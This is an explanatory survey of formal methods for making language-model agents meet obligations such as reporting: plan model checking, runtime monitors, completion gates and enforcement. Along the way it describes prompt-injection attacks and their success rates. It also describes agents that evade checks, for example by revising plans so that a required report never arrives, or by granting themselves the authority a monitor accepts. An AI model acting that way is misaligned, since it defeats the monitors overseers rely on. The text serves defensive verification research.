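A trainer who uses 1,000-step episodes can at least set a target that fits that length, such as "at least one check-in in any ten consecutive steps, up to step 1,000". This target is finitary, so training can in principle come with a guarantee for it, and a test can measure how often the agent meets it. A good test result is evidence only about runs of that length. If the agent will run for a month, either the tests have to include month-long runs or an external monitor has to detect when the check-ins stop.

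## Checking an agent's plan before it runs

If an agent writes out its whole plan before acting, a program can examine every run the plan allows, including runs that never end, whereas tests cover only the runs someone performs.

### Searching every possible run

*Model checking* does this by exhaustive search. The checker takes a temporal-logic formula and a finite graph whose nodes are states and whose arrows are possible steps. It either confirms that the formula holds or returns a *counterexample*, a run that violates it. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, who developed the method in the early 1980s, write in *Model Checking* (2009) that some engineers use model checkers only for the counterexamples.

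Because the graph branches, a formula has to specify which branches it covers. *Computation tree logic* (CTL) does this by putting a letter in front of each temporal operator:

- AF p: on every path from here, p eventually holds.
- EF p: on some path from here, p eventually holds.

AG p means that p holds in every state on every path. An obligation to report must be written as AF report, which means that every path eventually reaches a state where report holds. EF report requires this of only some path, so it is true of an agent that could report but never does.

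To find the states where AF report holds, the checker works backwards:

1. Mark every state in which *report* is true.
2. Mark every state whose arrows all lead to marked states.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

Every unmarked state has an arrow to another unmarked state. A checker that follows these arrows must eventually revisit a state, because the graph is finite. The counterexample is a path into a loop, with no report anywhere along the path or in the loop. Because the checker has the whole graph, it can refute "eventually reports", which no finite run can do.

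The main obstacle is the size of the graph. A system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ combined states. A single plan has far fewer states, especially if the model leaves out most of the data.

### From a plan to a state machine

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies model checking to the plans of language-model agents. It extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. In CaMeL, one model writes the plan from the user's request alone, as a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts data from untrusted text, such as an address from an email. An interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call against a policy when the program reaches it. Because the policy is applied only to calls the program reaches, it can block a bad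 call but can't detect a missing one.

CaMeLoT checks the program before the interpreter runs it:

1. A parser splits the program into tool calls, assignments, branches and loops.
2. A translator turns these into a finite state machine. At an "if", the machine can take either branch, and at a loop it can go round again or leave.
3. The translator labels the states. For a tool x, *call_x* is true in the state that calls it, and *x_called* stays true from then on. Other labels record whether an argument comes from an untrusted source.
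4. A model checker called nuXmv tests the machine against CTL rules for the tools in the plan.
5. If a rule fails, CaMeLoT describes the counterexample in ordinary language and the planning model rewrites the plan. This continues until a plan passes or the permitted attempts run out.

### A ticket that stays open

The main example comes from a security operations centre, where analysts investigate signs of intrusion. An agent that opens an incident ticket must later resolve it or escalate it to the incident response (IR) team:

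AG(call_create_incident_ticket implies AF(call_resolve_incident or call_escalate_to_ir_team))

The valid plan makes eight tool calls and resolves the incident with the last one. Deleting that call produces an invalid plan with only one possible run:

get_last_alert → check_sender_reputation → scan_attachments → confirm_host → create_incident_ticket → request_ir_approval → isolate_host → done → done → …

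The state machine stays in *done* once the plan has finished, so no path from the ticket's creation leads to a resolution or an escalation. The rule fails, and this run is the counterexample. The formal definition of liveness allows any continuation of a run, but the model checker checks only those in its graph, where a finished plan does nothing more.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for this scenario and one unsafe variant of the plan for each. CaMeLoT caught all seven variants. A simplified version of CaMeL, which tracked only untrusted data, caught only the one that blocked an internet address taken from a language model's output. The researchers expected this gap because they chose rules that per-call policies cannot naturally express. Only two variants left out a required later action, which was closing the ticket in one and isolating the host in the other. The rest acted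 in the wrong order or used untrusted data.

In four further tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans. Each test had one request meant to produce a good plan and one meant to produce a bad plan. CaMeLoT caught all four bad plans, including one that left the ticket open for the day shift, while the simplified CaMeL caught none. One of the bad requests told the model to skip the approval, so these tests don't show how often a planner omits a step without being told to. None of the paper's experiments measures how often the repair loop produces a plan that passes.

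A rule can easily require too much. One of the seven, AF(call_isolate_host), requires the agent to isolate the host on every path. A sensible plan might isolate the host only if the evidence confirms the alert, but the checker checks both branches and would reject that plan. The ticket rule avoids this problem because it applies only on paths where the agent has opened a ticket.

### Overlap with per-call policies

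CaMeLoT can also fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for tools with side effects in advance. The other six depend on facts that are only available at run time, such as who can read a shared file.

The researchers compared the two systems on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans. The tests included no attacks, and plan repair was mostly switched off.

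| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both allowed the plan and it worked | 42 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT allowed a working plan | 9 |
| Only CaMeL allowed a working plan | 7 |
| Both allowed the plan but it did not do the task | 22 |

Excluding the last row, the systems agreed on 59 of 75 tasks. The last row matters most for obligations because it covers the 22 tasks in which the plan broke no rule but still failed to do what the user had asked. A general security policy cannot catch this failure because it contains nothing about the user's request.

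### Obligations taken from the request

In a third experiment, CaMeLoT derived rules from the request itself. A language model chose from ten templates and filled in the names of tools. Ordinary code then rejected any unknown names and wrote the CTL formula. Four of the templates concern later actions:

| Template | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | some run calls a | EF(call_a) |
| All-path existence | every run calls a | AF(call_a) |
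| Response | each call of a leads to a call of b | AG(call_a implies AF call_b) |
| Enabled reachability | after a call of a, a call of b remains possible | AG(call_a implies EF call_b) |

A fifth template, "until", requires a to occur and forbids b until it does. The remaining five only restrict what the agent may do, for instance by listing the permitted side effects.

The templates with EF do not require the agent to act. In the paper's banking example, the user asks the agent to check recent transactions and change the password if anything looks suspicious. CaMeLoT extracts the rule that a password change must remain possible after the check. AF would be wrong because the transactions may all be harmless. But the state machine omits "if" conditions, so a plan that changes the password only when nothing looks suspicious would also satisfy the EF rule.

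Nikolaou and colleagues evaluated the extraction in three ways. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 named exactly the required tools with side effects for 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, or 88 with credit for conditional actions. This score doesn't measure whether the model chose AF or EF correctly.

They then asked four models to write CTL directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote only valid formulas with known names on 96 of the 97 tasks, and GPT-4.1 nano did so on 12. With the templates, Haiku did so on all 97. The templates therefore mainly prevent the kind of error that the weaker model made.

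The final test used 20 cases, each with one correct and one violating plan. The extracted formulas accepted every correct plan, blocked every violating one and matched the equivalent handwritten formulas. Only two of the 20 cases used the all-path or response templates, so the test provides little evidence about obligations to act.

### A call is not an effect

The ticket rule refers only to tool calls. *call_resolve_incident* is true when the plan reaches that call, even if the tool doesn't close the ticket. The rule also doesn't identify the ticket, so one call can satisfy it for two tickets, as with unnumbered requests.

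Even the valid plan has a gap of this kind. It requests approval and then isolates the host without checking the answer, and the approval rule requires only that the request come first. If the IR team refuses, either the plan isolates the host anyway or the approval tool stops the plan and leaves the ticket open. The checker finds neither problem because it doesn't look inside tool calls and assumes the plan always continues to the next step. CaMeL's own policies can also leave a ticket open if they refuse a call after the agent has opened it.

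A designer could add an arrow from every tool call to a failure state. The plan would then satisfy the ticket rule only if it handled failures, for instance by escalating the ticket. But the escalation call can fail too, so the designer eventually has to assume that some call works.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) makes this division explicit. Its agents have programmed beliefs, goals and plans, and they direct a separate control system. The method checks an agent's choices for every combination of incoming information, without modelling the physical world. It therefore replaces "something good eventually happens" with "the agent eventually believes that something good has happened". The guarantee covers the agent's decisions, and designers can derive more by adding stated assumptions about the environment.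 It is weaker than Singh's standard for commitments, which judges fulfilment by the state of the world. In the ticket example, a plan check can show that the agent will call the tool, but someone still has to establish that the tool closes the right ticket.

### Loops that might never end

Suppose the backup agent's plan loops over five log files and then reports. The program leaves the loop after five rounds, but CaMeLoT's state machine does not count rounds, so it has a path on which the agent reads forever. The formula AF report is therefore false for the state machine, even though the actual program always reports.

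Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of loops can block safe plans. They list AF(done), which requires the plan to finish, among the patterns CaMeLoT supports, but they mention no fairness assumption. If the state machine works as they describe, every plan with a reachable loop fails AF(done), and CaMeLoT sends the plan back to the planning model for repair even though it may be correct. This problem does not arise in the security example because its valid plan has no loops.

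The usual remedy is to assume that the run eventually leaves the loop. The RWTH Aachen lecture slides *Fairness in CTL Model checking* explain that this assumption can be written into an LTL formula but not a CTL formula, so a CTL checker has to ignore paths that violate it. In NuSMV, a checker related to nuXmv, the manual page *FAIRNESS declarations* says that the designer declares a condition, and the path quantifiers A and E then cover only the paths on which that condition is true infinitely often.

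For the backup agent, the condition could be "not inside the loop". A run that reads forever then no longer counts, but a run that reports and finishes does, because it stays in *done*, which is outside the loop. The table shows what this changes for four plans.

| Plan | EF report | AF report | AF report, with fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads five logs one by one, then reports | true | true | true |
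| Loops over the logs, then reports | true | false | true |
| Reports only if it finds the cause | true | false | false |
| Enters a loop with no exit | false | false | true |

In the last row, "every fair path leads to a report" is true only because no path from the start satisfies the fairness condition. Checking EF report as well reveals the fault.

The fairness assumption also needs a justification. It is sound for a loop over a fixed list, but if the agent searches until it is satisfied, the assumption rules out the delay that the check should find. For a loop with a known limit, the designer can instead add a counter to the state machine. The counter adds states but makes the fairness assumption unnecessary.

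### Two tools that look similar

Some agents run inside a fixed workflow graph, whose nodes are model calls, tool calls and human approvals. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs from four agent frameworks and checks them before deployment. The check treats every branch as possible, whichever one the language model would choose.

AgentProof's rule "a -> F b" is weaker than the response property it resembles, because its automaton signals a violation only if a occurs a second time before b. A workflow that opens one ticket and never closes it therefore passes. Adding a deadline of k steps does not help if the workflow ends before the deadline. Xavier and colleagues deliberately limited the language to safety properties. All 15 of their example policies fit it, but they concede that they wrote both the policies and the language, so requirements outside the language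 were unlikely to come up.

AgentProof comes closer to liveness with a separate check that an exit remains reachable from every reachable node, written in CTL as AG EF exit. This check found a brainstorming workflow that had no exit, so the agents took turns forever. The check would still pass a workflow that has an exit but never takes it. AgentProof found structural faults in five of 18 workflows that the researchers wrote to include typical faults. This set tests whether the tool can find known faults and doesn't measure how common they are in practice.

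Three of the 23 LTL templates in *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) are liveness rules, which require an eventual response with no deadline, for example to every request sent to an external tool server. However, AgentVerify checks recorded runs and running agents, not plans. A finished recording shows only whether the response came before the recording ended, and in practice Fang allows a server 50 steps to respond, which turns the rule into a deadline.

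On 15 synthetic scenarios, AgentVerify's analysis of complete recordings scored 86.67%, against 80% for simple checks before and after each action. The difference was not statistically significant, and Fang gives no separate results for the liveness templates. Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias. Of the three tools, only CaMeLoT can reject a plan in advance for opening a single ticket and never closing it.

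### Agents that change their plans

CaMeLoT needs a complete plan, but an agent that chooses one action at a time doesn't have one. Other agents write a plan and revise it as they learn more, and checking each revision is not enough to guarantee a report.

Suppose the backup agent plans to read three logs and then report. After the third log it finds a new lead, so it makes a new plan to read three more logs and then report. Both plans satisfy AF report. If the agent always revises its plan just before the last step, every plan it writes passes the check and the user never gets a report. The same can happen in frameworks that let agents change the workflow graph during a run, even if someone rechecks the graph after every change.

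A cap on revisions closes this gap. If the agent may revise its plan at most five times, it has to carry out the sixth plan to the end. Without a cap, something outside the plan has to track the report the agent still owes.

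## Monitoring a running agent for overdue obligations

The backup agent passes every plan check but still owes the user a report, because it always revises its plan before reaching the last step. A monitor outside the agent can track whether the report is still owed by reading the trace as the agent produces it. The monitor has only the beginning of one run, whereas a model checker has a graph of all possible runs.

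### Satisfied, violated or undecided

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite run, so a monitor needs a way to judge a beginning. Amjad and colleagues study the standard one, a three-valued logic introduced by Bauer and others. After a finite run u, the verdict on a formula φ is

- *satisfied* if φ is true of every infinite run that starts with u,
- *violated* if φ is false of every such run,
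- *undecided* otherwise.

The first two verdicts are final. The four formulas from the running example behave differently:

| Formula | Can the verdict become "satisfied"? | Can it become "violated"? |
|---|---|---|
| G not delete | no | yes, at the first deletion |
| F report | yes, at the first report | no |
| G(asked implies F report) | no | no |
| GF checkin | no | no |

The last two formulas stay undecided forever. Whatever has happened so far, the response property would be true if the agent reported at the next step and never received another request, and false if the user asked again and never got an answer. Similarly, check-ins could continue or stop at any point.

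Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, recalls how to build such a monitor from two Büchi automata, one for φ and one for "not φ". The verdict is "violated" once the automaton for φ can no longer accept any continuation, "satisfied" once the automaton for "not φ" can no longer do so, and "undecided" as long as both can.

The verdicts on individual rules don't always determine the verdict on their combination. For example, no finite run can settle whether an agent "keeps checking in forever" or whether it "eventually stops checking in for good". But no run satisfies both rules, so a monitor for the combination reports a violation before the agent's first step. Monitoring rules separately can miss such conflicts.

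A monitor can reach more verdicts if it has a model of the agent. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, defines verdicts by what an observer can know, given the runs the system can produce. After the trace {asked} {done}, the standard definition leaves "eventually reports" undecided, but a monitor can report a violation if, in its model, a stopped agent stays stopped. That verdict is wrong if someone restarts the agent.

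### Monitorability

Bauer and others call a property *monitorable* if, after every finite run, some finite continuation leads to a final verdict. Pnueli and Zaks had earlier defined monitorability for one finite run at a time. Amjad and colleagues characterise both notions and place them in a hierarchy.

"Never deletes" and "eventually reports" are monitorable, since one more step could violate the first or satisfy the second. The response and recurrence properties are not monitorable, because no finite run can prove or refute them.

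Monitorability does not guarantee a verdict, though. If the agent never reports, the monitor for F report stays undecided forever. A monitorable rule can also contain an obligation that the monitor never checks. For example, "G not delete and GF checkin" is monitorable because a deletion could refute it at any time, but its monitor can't detect that the check-ins have stopped.

### Judging the run at its end

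One solution is to treat the run as finite. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces*, use four verdicts. A formula is *currently* satisfied or violated if that would be the result were the run to end now, but a continuation could still change it. It is *permanently* satisfied or violated if no continuation could change the result. Every formula of LTL over finite traces is monitorable in this sense. For example, G(asked implies F report) is currently violated while a request is open and currently satisfied once the agent has reported.

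Their method, *progression*, rewrites the formula after each step so that only the part still to be checked remains:

| State just read | What remains |
|---|---|
| {asked} | F report, and G(asked implies F report) |
| {} | F report, and G(asked implies F report) |
| {report} | G(asked implies F report) |

The extra "F report" records that the agent still has to report. In tests without arithmetic, progression handled 18% more cases than automata built in advance, which timed out on large formulas. Where both methods succeeded, the automata were about twice as fast.

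The drawback of finite-trace logic is that someone has to decide when the run is over. An honest agent is "currently violating" the response property the whole time it is working on a request, so this verdict is useless as an alarm. If the run ends only when the agent stops, an agent that neither reports nor stops never receives a final verdict.

The logic also changes the meaning of recurrence. Because nothing follows the last state of a finite run, GF checkin is true exactly when the agent checks in at that state. An agent that is silent for a month and then checks in as its final act satisfies the formula. GF(checkin or done) is true of every run that ends in *done*, even if the agent never checked in.

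### A request at step 3 with a ten-step deadline

The other solution is to set a deadline. Suppose the rule is G(asked implies F≤10 report) and the user asks at step 3, so the report is due by step 13. The agent reports at step 16 and stops at step 17.

| Step | What happens | Verdict with the deadline | Verdict without it | Finite-trace verdict without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | no request yet | undecided | undecided | currently satisfied |
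| 3 | the user asks | undecided, 10 steps left | undecided | currently violated |
| 8 | the agent checks in | undecided, 5 steps left | undecided | currently violated |
| 12 | the agent reads a log | undecided, 1 step left | undecided | currently violated |
| 13 | the agent reads another log | violated | undecided | currently violated |
| 16 | the agent reports | violated | undecided | currently satisfied |
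| 17 | the agent stops and the run ends | violated | undecided | satisfied |

Only the deadline produces an alarm while the user is still waiting. If the agent had reported at step 11 instead, the rule as a whole would have stayed undecided, because the agent could still miss the deadline for a later request. A monitor with a separate entry for each request can reach a verdict on each one separately. The entry "a report within ten steps of request 1" would be satisfied at step 11, and it always has a final verdict by step 13.

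A deadline also needs a reliable clock. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, warns that a clock that counts events runs differently when some of them are filtered out. If the monitor receives messages but not log reads, ten of its steps may be fifty of the agent's. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, describe how one tool call can make several facts true at once, while a monitor that receives them one by one counts several steps. Its time limits then drift without any error message. A step clock also stops when a tool call hangs, so the monitor needs a signal from outside the agent, such as a periodic heartbeat, to make it check what is due.

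### What current monitors for language-model agents check

Most recent monitors for language-model agents check permissions. Their rules require some event to have happened before a risky action, as in "whenever the agent deletes something, someone approved it before".

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) call five rules of this form "obligations", although they prohibit unapproved actions. The rules cover deleting data, switching off protection, making payments, sending data out and operating devices. The researchers wrote them in metric first-order temporal logic, which adds time limits and variables for data such as payees. They then replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from chains of harmless-looking tool calls.

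The rules fired on 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o and on 71.8% of the STAC attacks. They also fired on 36 of 123 AgentDojo runs without an attack (29.3%). These false alarms occurred because AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, not because the work was slow. The rules therefore flagged payments and emails that the user had requested.

These recordings have no timestamps, so they can't be used to test a reporting deadline. Each AgentDojo run also has exactly one user message, so none can include a second request that goes unanswered. To test time limits, the researchers wrote their own logs, in which the monitor accepted a data export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after. Even in these logs, the limit applies to the age of a permission, not to how long the agent may take to act.

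In Ferrando's experiment, rules restrict how an incident-response agent repairs systems and sends reports, but no rule requires it to do either. It may repair a system only after a recent approval and a recent backup point, and it may send reports only to approved addresses and without secrets. On seven scripted runs, two monitors together blocked all six unsafe requests and none of the 28 safe ones. With either monitor alone, two unsafe requests went through. The scripts test whether the monitors work together, so we can't infer much from these figures about how often the monitors would fail in practice.

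The evacuation study by Kekatos and colleagues comes closer to an obligation, since its policy says that urgent casualties must be evacuated within the hour. But the monitor checks this only at launch, by testing whether the casualty was registered less than an hour earlier. It therefore blocks a launch attempted after 61 minutes as a violation, but an agent that never launches doesn't violate the rule. The researchers acknowledge that their framework cannot express "the casualty must reach a surgical facility".

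In 400 simulated episodes, a planner that had no access to the rules reached a forbidden state 77% of the time without the monitor and never with it. With the monitor, the planner delivered the casualty's record in 85% of episodes, down from 100%. In the other 60 episodes, it could not reach any permitted facility. The researchers measured these missing deliveries, but no rule in the monitor counts them.

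Their monitor already gives tentative verdicts when the evidence is weak, as with a keyword match in free text. They explain that an obligation rule would add a second kind of uncertainty, because the agent may still act later. The monitor would have to distinguish the two, because "probably not a real report" and "no report yet" call for different responses.

All three monitors are designed to give a verdict when the agent attempts an action, but an agent that fails to report may attempt nothing. Ferrando's system lets the operator choose whether an inconclusive verdict permits or blocks an action. For G(asked implies F report) every verdict is inconclusive, so the monitor either never intervenes or blocks every action, including the report.

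*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling…* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents RAS-Eval, a benchmark that includes obligations. Its 956 "utility" specifications define what a run must achieve across 200 ordinary tasks, while separate security specifications describe forbidden effects, such as leaking a secret. A language model wrote the utility specifications, and the researchers revised 128 of them after spot checks, mostly because they were too strict.

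RAS-Eval judges finished runs. It adds a final state that repeats forever and contains no tool calls, so "eventually calls the tool" is false if the run has no such call. Under this convention, GF checkin (the agent always eventually checks in again) is false of every finished run, whereas in finite-trace logic it depends on whether the agent checks in at the last state. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the OpenCode agent program, runs under attack met 87.4% of their utility specifications on average, while the attack succeeded in 93.8% of them. An agent can therefore meet nearly all its obligations and still take a forbidden action. Because the verdicts come after the run, they can be used to grade an agent but not to alert anyone that a report is overdue.

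### Events the monitor cannot see

If the monitor misses a deletion, it does not detect the violation. If it misses a report, it raises a false alarm when the deadline passes, and if it misses a request, it never records the agent's obligation. These errors add to the labelling function's mistakes about events it does receive.

Ferrando states that if two runs look the same to a monitor but require different verdicts, no monitor limited to those observations can be right about both. In one test, Ferrando removed the incident numbers from the events, and the monitor accepted an approval for incident A as permission to report on incident B. Unnumbered requests cause the same problem for a monitor of obligations.

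Tool calls alone often don't show whether the agent did its job. When Fu and colleagues rechecked the same runs without any observations of files or other surroundings, the verdict on task completion changed for 25.9% of runs and the verdict on security for 47.0%. In runs where the attack was hidden in an add-on's code, measured completion fell from 84.8% to 52.6%.

The agent may also be able to produce the evidence that it complied. In the evacuation study, the tools let the agent grant itself the authority to release a record, and the monitor's timing rule accepted this. The researchers then had the system record who issued each authority and ignore any issued by the agent. For the backup agent, the program that delivers messages, not the agent, should record the report.

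Some failures produce no event at all. Suppose the request drops out of the agent's context at step 5 and the agent carries on with other work. Bollig gives abstract examples of such hidden errors. In one, a faulty run looks like a normal run forever, so no observer can detect the fault. In another, a sign always appears eventually, but the delay has no upper limit. In a third, the error shows up as a gap in a signal that otherwise comes at every step. Regular check-ins can make some silent failures show up as gaps of this kind, but an agent that has forgotten one request may keep checking in about another.

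### Early and late alarms

Even with complete observations, an alarm at the deadline does not show that the agent has stalled, since a hard fault may take longer to find. Suppose the agent stalls on 20 of 1,000 requests and never reports on them. It reports on the other 980, half of them within 6 steps, 90% within 10 and 99% within 25.

| Deadline | Alarms on honest work | Alarms on stalls | Share of alarms that are stalls |
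|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 490 | 20 | 4% |
| 10 steps | 98 | 20 | 17% |
| 25 steps | 10 | 20 | 67% |

Every deadline catches all 20 stalls, but longer deadlines catch them later. The last column also gives the probability that an agent has stalled if it has not reported by that step. If a false alarm wastes 5 minutes of someone's time and ignoring a stall wastes 25, an alarm is worthwhile once that probability exceeds 1/6, which happens here at about step 10. If false alarms took more time to handle, waiting longer would be better. A designer can also set two limits, with a less disruptive response such as a status request at step 10 and a recorded violation at step 25.

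Such a calculation needs data on how long a properly working agent takes, preferably for each kind of task. None of the four studies measured how often a deadline would flag such an agent just for being slow.

A late alarm is less harmful for an obligation than for a prohibition. In the AgentDojo replay by Kekatos and colleagues, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, with a median lead of one tool call, and only at that call in another 17.7%. An alarm raised after a payment has gone out cannot stop it, but an agent alerted to a missing report at step 13 can still file it at step 16.

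Sometimes a monitor can detect a violation before the deadline. Winkler and colleagues extend their method to rules with arithmetic. For example, suppose an agent must send a report by a deadline, its budget falls at every step, and it can only send the report while at least three units are left. If the budget drops to two before the agent has reported, the agent can no longer satisfy the rule, and the monitor can flag a permanent violation even if the deadline is an hour away. No algorithm can do this for every rule with arithmetic, so the monitor may fail to reach a verdict.

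## Making the agent act: completion gates, added actions and escalation

An alarm at the deadline alerts someone to a missing report but doesn't produce it. Most tools that intervene in an agent's run block actions, and an agent that has stopped working proposes no actions to block. If the agent is still reading logs, blocking the next read doesn't get the report written either. At best, blocking removes an alternative to the required action, as when LogicGuard's rules kept a Minecraft planner from exploring until it had the right tools.

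### Halting, suppressing and inserting

Schneider, co-author of the 1985 definition of liveness, studied monitors whose only power is to halt a program before a step that would break a policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties:

1. The monitor decides from the steps so far and the step the program is about to take.
2. If it rejects a run, it therefore does so at some finite point.
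3. It would reject every other run with the same beginning, because it would have seen the same steps.
4. Every rejected run thus has a bad prefix, which makes the policy a safety property.

The monitor enforces "never deletes a file" by halting the agent just before its first deletion. Halting cannot enforce "eventually reports", because an agent that has not yet reported could still do so later, and halting would prevent that.

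A halting monitor can't enforce every safety property, and the theorem doesn't say it can. "Report within ten minutes" is a safety property, but if the agent hasn't reported by minute nine, halting it still leaves the user without a report at minute ten. The deadline lets the monitor detect a missing report, but the monitor can't prevent one by halting the agent.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Edit Automata* (2005) and *Run-Time Enforcement of Nonsafety Policies* (2009), also let the monitor *suppress* an action, so that the program continues without it, and *insert* an action that the program did not take. The edited run must always satisfy the policy, and the monitor must not change the meaning of a run that already satisfies it.

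Suppose the backup agent may delete old logs as long as it eventually reports having done so. The monitor suppresses each deletion, waits for the report, and then inserts the deletion just before it. If the report never comes, no deletion happens. The monitor thus enforces the liveness property G(delete implies F report) without making the agent report. This works only if the agent can carry on without the result of the deletion.

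For an example of insertion alone, take an agent that tries to stop while a request is open. The monitor inserts a report before the stop:

{asked} {} {done} becomes {asked} {} {report} {done}

Roughly, such monitors can enforce a property if an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings would be acceptable if the run stopped there. The deletion rule meets this condition, but the rule "from some point on, the agent asks no more questions" does not. A run in which the agent keeps asking questions forever breaks that rule, even though every finite beginning of the run is acceptable.

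Suppression doesn't help with the user's request, because the monitor can't undo the request. It has to insert the report instead. Whenever it does so, the agent might have been about to report by itself, so the designer again has to set a deadline. The monitor can only insert actions it can perform itself. A small program can send a message or call a nurse, but it can't find out why the backup failed.

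### Refusing to accept "done"

If only the agent can do the work, the surrounding program can at least refuse to let it stop early. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, built such a completion gate into a system called SpecHarness. They tested it on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in which agents use tools and produce files. SpecHarness works as follows:

1. A language model extracts requirements from the task prompt, the workspace and any instruction files given to the agent.
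2. A requirement becomes a mandatory obligation only if a program can check it reliably. Vague or subjective requirements remain advice.
3. The agent works as usual, but it can't mark an obligation as fulfilled. A checking program inspects the actual result and records a pass or a failure.
4. If the agent later changes a file that a check relied on, the recorded pass expires.
5. When the agent asks to finish, SpecHarness accepts only if every mandatory obligation has a current pass. Otherwise it reports which requirement failed, and the agent can try to repair it.

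In one task, the agent builds a web page that uses a local copy of a graphics library. The page passes its check, but a later edit cancels the pass, so the agent has to repair the link to the library and pass the check again before it can finish.

Averaged over seven models, the share of tasks that passed the benchmark's own tests rose from 61.1% to 73.1%. The share of runs that the system accepted as complete despite failing those tests fell from 32.8% to 12.8%. Agents used 1.53 times as many tokens and took 1.24 times as long. The comparison covers the whole package, including the feedback and the extra repair attempts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of refusing completion.

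A gate can also be too strict. When the researchers let the full system block on checks that had not proved reliable, it accepted fewer failed runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (5.7% instead of 6.9%), but its pass rate dropped from 85.1% to 79.3% of tasks.

The gate enforces "not done W fulfilled", where W is the weak until from the earlier patterns, so an agent that never finishes satisfies the rule. In the experiments, a time limit and a cap on interactions ended such runs. Of the 164 runs that still failed, Li and colleagues attribute 51 to exhausted repairs or interactions. About 14% of all runs failed without being accepted (the total minus the passes and the wrongly accepted runs), so their users at least did not receive a false "done".

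### Ending a run with an obligation open

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which intervenes while the model is generating a tool call. In its rule language, an "After" rule can require the agent to close every file it opens, and an "Exists" rule can require it to make a particular call at some point.

Before each call, Agent-C uses a solver to check whether the trace with that call added could still be extended to satisfy all the rules. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. This check never catches a delay in closing a file, because the agent could always close it later.

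When the agent gives its final answer, Agent-C runs a different check, on whether the trace may end there. If a file is still open, the check fails, and Agent-C ends the run with an error marker and returns no answer. A run can therefore end with an unmet obligation, and the proof of compliance with the rules covers only runs that end with the "safe" marker. A designer could instead return the unmet obligation to the model, as SpecHarness does.

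Kamath and colleagues evaluated Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. Every agent with Agent-C followed the policies in every run. On the ordinary shop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them in 93.0% of runs without Agent-C, and adding it increased the share of tasks completed within the rules from 76.5% to 80.5%. But the policies the paper describes in detail are preconditions, such as identifying the customer before opening an order. Perfect compliance with such rules is weak evidence about whether agents would carry out a duty that comes later.

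### Duties attached to a permission

Some duties arise because the agent did something it was allowed to do. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, describe AgenticRei, a policy engine for such cases. (*Deontic* logic deals with permission, prohibition and obligation.) In one example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the chief information security officer:

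1. The engine intercepts the installation and extracts who wants to do what to which machine.
2. It finds a permission with the duty to notify attached.
3. The installation goes ahead, and the engine adds the duty to the result that the agent reads.
4. A separate component records the duty with a deadline.
5. If the deadline passes without a notification, that component triggers an escalation.

A policy can also waive a duty. In a banking example, an agent that makes a large payment must file a report with the authorities within 15 days, unless the other party belongs to an exempt class.

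The engine registers the duty whatever the language model does, but relies on the agent to carry it out. If the agent ignores the added text, the software is already installed and the officer learns of it only through the escalation. For a simple notification, the designer could reverse the order and allow the installation only after the officer's system has confirmed receipt. Blocking can enforce this order, but it can't enforce a report on how the installation went, because that report has to come afterwards.

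Joshi and colleagues measured only speed, finding that a decision took less than 10 milliseconds. They did not test how often agents carried out their duties. They also have not settled what counts as proof that an agent did so. They propose a signed receipt from the officer's system, which would be harder to fake than the agent's statement that it sent a message.

### Returning the action to carry out

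In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues describe SLEEC@run.time, which comes closest to inserting a missing action. They built it for a care robot in a rehabilitation centre, not for a language-model agent. A monitor turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the patient is asleep". When a condition changes, a rule engine determines which obligation applies, and another component translates that obligation into tasks. These tasks override the robot's existing plan, and the robot doesn't have to propose an action first.

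One rule covers patients who are not ready at mealtime. Each row applies only if its own conditions and those of every row above it hold, and the last row that applies determines the action.

| Condition | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| The patient is not ready | Remind them to eat |
| The patient is asleep | Wake them gently within 5 minutes, otherwise alert a nurse |
| The patient is in REM sleep | Let them sleep and inform a nurse |
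| The patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia | Alert a nurse |

The second row has a deadline and a fallback, which an overdue obligation needs. But the prototype on the real robot doesn't implement time limits, so the nurse would not get an alert after five minutes.

In 750 tests with random conditions, the system returned the expected obligation every time, in 76 milliseconds on average. The tests simulated both the conditions and the robot's actions. They show that the engine applies the rules as written, but not that the rules are right. For example, as formally defined, this rule gives an awake patient at risk of hypoglycaemia only a reminder to eat, because the last row applies only in REM sleep.

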